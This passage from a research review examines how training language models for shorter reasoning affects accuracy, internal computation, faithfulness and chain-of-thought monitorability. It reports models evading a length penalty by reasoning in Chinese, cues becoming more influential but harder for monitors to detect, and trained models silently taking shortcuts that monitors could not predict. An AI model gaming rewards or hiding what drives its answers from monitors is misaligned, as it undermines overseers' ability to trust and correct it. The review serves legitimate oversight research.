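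Other training methods aim more directly at early stopping. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (Silvestri and Cetin, 2026) describes cutting off a model's reasoning at random points and training it to give the answer it would have given after reasoning in full. The model's reasoning became shorter even though the training didn't reward brevity. With 128 tokens of reasoning allowed, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 26% to 64%. But when the model was trained on Dolci Math, a much harder dataset, its accuracy on that dataset fell from 34% to 24% with 8,192 tokens allowed. This is probably because the early part of a long solution often doesn't contain enough to determine the answer, so the training encourages guessing. Training on GSM8K instead raised the model's accuracy on Dolci Math from 34% to 39%.

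Lin and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a model to prefer the shorter of two correct solutions. Its reasoning quickly became shorter, but its accuracy fell sharply. They then used fewer of these pairs and added pairs in which further reasoning had turned a wrong answer into a right one.

### Three savings that look alike in a token count

These methods remove different parts of a solution. In the robe problem, a model could skip a step of the derivation by going straight to three bolts without working out the white fibre. It could also leave out the sentence announcing the calculation, or stop at three instead of adding the bolts up again. Each of these changes would lower the token count.

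Munkhbat and colleagues mostly removed wordy text, and Lorup mostly removed reasoning that came after the answer had settled. Neither result shows that a model can skip steps in ordinary mathematics. Liu and colleagues tested that directly on GSM8K, and their model barely managed it.

A model trained on its own shortest correct solutions learns whichever omissions are common among them, which may be introductory phrases in one model and repeated checks in another. The effect of the same length pressure could also change over time, because once a model has little filler or checking left to remove, further shortening may have to cut steps from the derivation. None of these experiments followed a model long enough to test this.

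### Which steps can go, and when shortening starts to hurt

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, looked for removable steps by measuring how predictable each one was. Before writing a token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The entropy of these probabilities is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next and high when many continuations are plausible. Li and colleagues define the entropy of a step by adding up the values for its tokens:

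$$H(S_i \mid S_{<i}) = \sum_j \left(-\sum_w p(w \mid c_{i,j}) \log_2 p(w \mid c_{i,j})\right)$$

Sᵢ is the step, S₍<ᵢ₎ is everything before it, and p(w | cᵢ,ⱼ) is the probability of token w at position j, given the text so far. They prove that a step's entropy limits how much information it can add about the answer once all the other steps are known, so a step that the model could easily have predicted adds little.

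In a trial on 50 problems, researchers replaced the most predictable 80% of steps with a placeholder and asked the model for its final answer, and accuracy did not fall. Removing steps at random began to lower accuracy at about 40%, and removing the least predictable steps lowered it immediately. The saving in tokens was only about 30% on a 500-problem sample from MATH with a 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, a short competition exam, two of the models each lost about seven percentage points, or two problems.

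Easy tests can understate how much this kind of pruning hurts accuracy. QwQ-32B, the largest model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 94.1% on GSM8K with its full reasoning and 93.9% with none, so removing steps could hardly lower its score. On AIME 2024, it scored 79.1% with full reasoning, 74.1% after pruning and 62.1% with no reasoning.

This experiment also differs from step skipping because the model had written its full reasoning before Li and colleagues removed anything, so it had the predictable steps available when it wrote the others. The experiment shows that the model can find the answer from the steps that remain, but not that it could have written those steps without the removed ones. When Li and colleagues trained a model to leave gaps as it wrote, its accuracy on the MATH sample fell from 88.2% to 85.0%, while it used about a third fewer tokens. They also counted every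 block of text between blank lines as a step, so the predictable steps may include filler and repeated checks as well as parts of the derivation.

How much to shorten reasoning depends on the model and the problem. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained versions of three models by reinforcement learning with different length penalties. Accuracy often peaked at a middle length, much as Wu and colleagues had found with chains of additions. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version with no penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. But for Qwen3-1.7B, the version with no penalty did as well as the best penalised version or slightly better.

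Nohara and colleagues asked each model the same question many times and traced the peak to two opposing effects. In most of the cases they examined closely, the shortest reasoning produced scattered answers. As reasoning grew longer, the most common answer was correct on more problems, but past a certain length individual attempts differed from it more often. Reasoning of moderate length may therefore be best for a user who takes a single answer, but longer reasoning can keep improving a majority vote over many attempts.

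## What shortened reasoning tells a reader about how the answer was reached

Completeness, faithfulness and monitorability are separate properties of a model's written reasoning. The reasoning is complete if it includes every step, and faithful to the extent that it reflects what determines the model's answers. It is monitorable to the extent that someone who reads only the reasoning can detect a given influence on the answer, such as a hint in the question. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and step counts, so their results cover only how much the models wrote down.

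A complete derivation can still be unfaithful, because the model may write a step and then ignore it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines the extreme case as

$$\hat f_2(e_1, e_2) = f(e_1) \quad \text{for every } e_1 \text{ and } e_2$$

Here e₁ is the problem, e₂ is the intermediate step in the model's context, and f̂₂ is the solution it then gives. The equation means that the solution depends only on the problem, not on the intermediate step. The paper's name for this is "skip-step reasoning", which is confusing because the step is written out. Changing the step is one way to test for it. In the robe problem, the line for white fibre could be changed from one bolt to five. If the model then answers seven, it used the line, and if it still answers three, it didn't. Comparing the original text with a correct derivation can't show whether the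 model used the line.

Conversely, if a model wrote one sentence saying that its answer follows a colleague's suggestion, a reader would learn of that influence even with most of the derivation missing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) has separate tests for detecting influences and for identifying steps. Some tests change the model's input and measure whether a monitor, usually another language model, can tell why the answer changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solution paths and measure whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took, which is more relevant to step skipping.

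### Why a missing step is ambiguous

When a model writes 47 + 85 = 132 in one line, it may have added 7 and 5 internally and carried the 1, used a learned rule that skips that step, or guessed. A learned rule can be sound, like the one for cancelling turns in the directions task.

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) produced both internal calculation and an unsound rule with the same kind of model. They trained GPT-2 models to answer chains of additions and subtractions without writing any steps. When the lines of each problem always came in the order of calculation, the model solved every problem of up to five steps and nearly 90% of those with seven. They traced each intermediate result from one step to the next by swapping parts of the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes for each token at each layer) between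 problems.

When the lines came in random order, accuracy fell and the model learned to combine the numbers directly. For a = 5 + 2 and b = a + 4, adding all three numbers gives 11 without finding a. This fails for b = 9 − a, where the numbers that make up a have to change sign. Larger language models answering without written steps had trouble with the same kind of problem.

Training that gradually removes steps can teach a model to carry them out internally. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a method similar to Liu and colleagues' loop, except that the model never writes its own shortened solutions. Training starts with full written working for products of two four-digit numbers, and each stage removes a fixed number of tokens from the front of the working until only the question and answer remain. A two-layer model trained this way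 got every product right, while one trained only on questions and answers got fewer than 1% right.

The successful model appears to hold running sums internally. In 12 × 34, the running sum for the tens digit is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the model should write 0 and carry 1. Bai and colleagues could read such sums from its hidden states much more accurately than from those of the failed model. They also found that the successful model stored products of digit pairs at earlier positions and retrieved them when writing the answer. As a further check, they trained a model without written working but with an added objective of predicting the running sum, and it also learned to multiply perfectly.

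On longer problems, a model may keep a less complete internal record of its intermediate results. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a small model trained to reason in a few internal vectors instead of text. Each step multiplied the previous result by a new number, added 1 and kept the remainder after division by 50. Liang and Pan could read all the intermediate results from the hidden states on problems with two or three steps, but usually only the last one or two on problems with four or more. Some early results may not be worth keeping, since multiplying by 25, for example, preserves only whether the previous result was odd or even. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number, which prevents most of this information loss, accuracy dropped and the intermediate results became harder to find or disappeared.

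### Reading a calculation from a row of dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for unwritten intermediate results in much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They placed filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between a question and the space for its answer. In one question, the model had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 + 6. The dots contain no information about either number, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. The gains were smaller on sums of two facts, where DeepSeek V3 went from 21.1% to 24.1%.

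To see what the models were computing, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens. A model normally turns its final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to hidden states from earlier layers, which shows which token each makes most likely. When the task was to add two facts, the first number tended to appear at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the total was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

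The numbers might still have been by-products that the model never used. To test this, Brauer and colleagues took two questions that shared one number and differed in the other, and copied the stored contents of the filler positions from one run (the donor) into the other. They then checked where the donor question's answer ranked among the tokens the model might write next. With 50 dots, copying the whole filler region moved that answer from 88th to 18th place on average. Copying only the 12 positions where the differing number was often readable produced 93% of that shift, while copying the other 41 moved the answer by 12 places. The readable positions therefore carried information that the model used. But they rarely controlled the answer completely. In a similar test with one recalled fact and 100 dots, the model gave the donor's answer in 13% of cases.

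Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. They combined the logit-lens readings across positions, removed tokens that scored highly on every question, and gave the top 50 to another language model to interpret. Across tasks and models, the best interpreter identified the values in 82 to 94% of correctly answered questions. It relied partly on context from words in the list, such as the names of elements. For DeepSeek V3's sums of two facts, it found both numbers 82.3% of the time, but only 36.4% when the list contained no words. For the systems of equations, which offered no such context, the intermediate value was among the top two numbers 82.1% of the time without any interpreter.

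A shortened solution gives the model fewer positions to compute at, whereas filler adds them. But intermediate values also appeared in the logit lens when DeepSeek V3 solved the equations without filler. They appeared in order across the layers at the answer position, so unwritten steps don't always need extra tokens. The method requires access to the model's hidden states, and Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names. A skipped line of algebra would be harder to identify this way because it contains a whole expression.

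### A value can be readable without being used

Many studies use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a value from a model's hidden states. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows why a successful probe is weak evidence that a model carried out a step. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of the country containing a given city, without writing the country. The country was readable at the last token of the question with 92 to 100% accuracy from the twelfth layer on. Yet replacing the whole hidden state at that token with one from a question about another country did not change the answer at any layer tested, up to the twentieth. The model used the country information at the city's name, earlier in the question. Changing only the part of the hidden state there that represented the country switched the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs.

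A value that a probe can read may also be a mixture of the inputs. Information about every token that Shalev Merin varied, including a colour word irrelevant to the problem, reached the last position of the question. A probe for a + b at that position may therefore succeed by reading a and b, even if the model never added them there. Probes can also miss information that is present. An ordinary probe read a digit copied from the question with only 12 to 27% accuracy, although comparisons between prompts that differed only in that digit showed that it was there.

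Shalev Merin also tested two-step arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly without written steps. If the model had worked out the first result and carried it forward, replacing its hidden states at the positions between that calculation and the answer should have changed the answer predictably. This happened in at most 0.3% of pairs. The model may have combined the original numbers late, or memorised answers for combinations of small numbers. So a correct answer with a step missing does not prove that the model carried out that step separately.

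### Faithfulness after training for shorter reasoning

Hidden states can show whether a model calculated a particular value, but most readers have only the text. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested how training for shorter reasoning affects what the text reveals. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think by reinforcement learning on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, with three forms of length pressure:

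- ThinkPrune cuts off each attempt at a fixed length and rewards the model if the answer is already there and correct. Attempts within the limit face no pressure to get shorter.
- L1 puts a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and subtracts a penalty for missing it in either direction. This resembles Liu and colleagues' step-count instruction, but the target is in tokens.
- A group length penalty (GLP) compares attempts at the same problem. If they run from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, a correct attempt gets a bonus at 1,000, nothing at 2,000 and a penalty at 3,000. Wrong answers never earn a bonus for being short.

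To measure faithfulness, Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked whether the reasoning helps an observer predict what the model will do on a similar case. Most of the tasks involve predicting an outcome for a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes. Three other language models saw the original question and answer, and predicted the model's answer for a different but similar person, first without its reasoning and then with it. The normalised simulatability gain is

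$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

where a_cot is the share of correct predictions with the reasoning and a_no the share without it. For the original Olmo3-7B, the reasoning raised prediction accuracy from 64.18% to 77.92%. That is 13.74 points out of a possible 35.82, or an NSG of 38.4%.

The table gives each model's NSG, with consistency in brackets. Consistency is the share of a model's ten answers to the same question that match its most common answer.

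| Training | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) | Olmo3-7B (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 29.8 (90.9) | 32.7 (89.1) | 38.4 (91.9) |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6 (91.3) | 29.0 (87.9) | 38.5 (91.5) |
| GLP | 33.1 (90.9) | 23.0 (84.9) | 29.7 (88.8) |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6 (89.4) | 24.6 (88.0) | 21.5 (84.7) |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4 (89.3) | 24.3 (87.1) | 21.3 (84.4) |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3 (87.8) | 26.4 (86.2) | 20.3 (83.2) |

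NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained settings, but shorter text was not the main reason. Across the 15 settings, changes in NSG correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and only weakly with changes in length (0.46). GLP cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% but raised its NSG, while Olmo3-7B had its lowest NSG with the largest L1 budget.

A model that gives different answers to the same question is hard to predict, even when its explanations are good. An observer could have reached the maximum NSG by always naming the model's most common answer. For Olmo3-7B, that maximum was 73.0% before training and 47.1% after L1 training with the 3,000-token budget. A drop in this maximum accounts for more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings where NSG fell, but only about a quarter for Qwen3-4B with the two smaller L1 budgets.

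The diabetes task shows the effect of inconsistency. The original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and it gave glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After L1 training with the 1,000-token budget, the model still described glucose as the main risk, but it also answered yes about half the time for prediabetic patients and a quarter of the time for those with normal glucose. NSG on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The stated reason may be as accurate as before, but the model no longer follows it reliably.

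The reasoning itself did become less useful when the model's answer changed between the two cases. In that situation, reading it made the observers slightly worse at predicting even before training, because it led them to expect the same answer again. Training lowered their accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

### Detecting an outside influence

Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue to a question, checked whether it changed the model's answer, and asked a monitor that saw only the reasoning whether the cue had influenced the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1, penalises both misses and false alarms, and allows for answers the model would have given anyway. If a model picks the suggested answer 50% of the time with a cue and 20% without, the cue accounts for at least 60% of those choices, so the monitor needs to flag only 60% of them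 for a full detection score.

One set of cues gave the model information about the user's views to test for sycophancy, the tendency to adjust an answer to suit the user. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest reasoning usually opened with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to it.

The other cues were sentences added to medical questions, such as one saying that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three lost more than 0.2 with the 512-token L1 budget. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. For that model, the cue about colleagues became harder to spot but more influential, raising the chance of the suggested answer by 31 percentage points instead of 21.

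The size of the drop depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning relative to the original model than on its absolute length. With the 512-token budget, Olmo3-7B wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen3-8B's 0.83.

The monitor failed in different ways for the two models. It classified Qwen3-8B as ignoring the cue in 40% of responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument in 37% of such responses, up from 11%. These cues may have been easier to miss than a user's political views because there are many other possible reasons for an answer to a medical question.

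### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

A smaller experiment by two researchers in 2026 found that reasoning became more faithful as the pressure to shorten it increased. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics, rewarding shorter correct answers. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and looked only at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The more the training had shortened a model's reasoning, the more often its text gave the hint as a reason for the answer. Even before training, shorter responses were more likely to give the hint as a reason, but the shift towards shorter responses explained only about two-fifths of the rise in the Qwen3-4B model trained with the strongest length penalty.

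This result depends on what counts as faithful. Arora and Zanette had earlier reported a decline in faithfulness, which they measured by searching the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". When the two researchers repeated that search on the same models, they got similar figures for all but one. But when a language model judged whether the reasoning attributed the answer to the hint, the rate rose with length pressure. For example, a model that mentions the professor's opinion and then writes that it must reason independently passes the word search but fails the stricter test.

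Suppose 60 of 100 hinted answers mention the hint before training, and 20 of those say they rely on it. If 45 mention it after training and 30 say they rely on it, mentions have fallen by a quarter while stated reliance has risen by half. The word search would also have missed part of the loss that Lewis-Lim et al. found, because Qwen3-4B often still mentioned the colleagues' opinion but presented it as mere confirmation. The choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because their monitor also judged influence and not just mention. The position of the hint in the prompt also made a large difference.

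The same training that made the model more open about hints also encouraged shortcuts. The two researchers asked Qwen3-4B to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one. The original model usually checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training, accuracy fell to 84%, and in half of the failures the model had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found nothing. In a programming task, the trained model often left out existing code that it should have copied into its answer, and a monitor reading its reasoning could not predict this.

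Other results are mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect of a word-count penalty on monitorability, although models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. They also note that work on simplified tasks found that monitorability fell. OpenAI found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and it lists limits on reasoning length as a possible risk. It also found that asking a model follow-up questions about its answer and reading the new reasoning helped a monitor, especially when the original reasoning was brief.

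All the training experiments on faithfulness and monitorability described here used reinforcement learning with length pressure. Liu and colleagues instead trained models to imitate short solutions that had passed a filter, and no published work appears to have tested the faithfulness or monitorability of models trained with their loop. Such a test should be possible, at least for addition, where the omitted digits and carries are known. Researchers could look for these values in the hidden states of a model from the fifth round, then replace them to see whether the answer changes.
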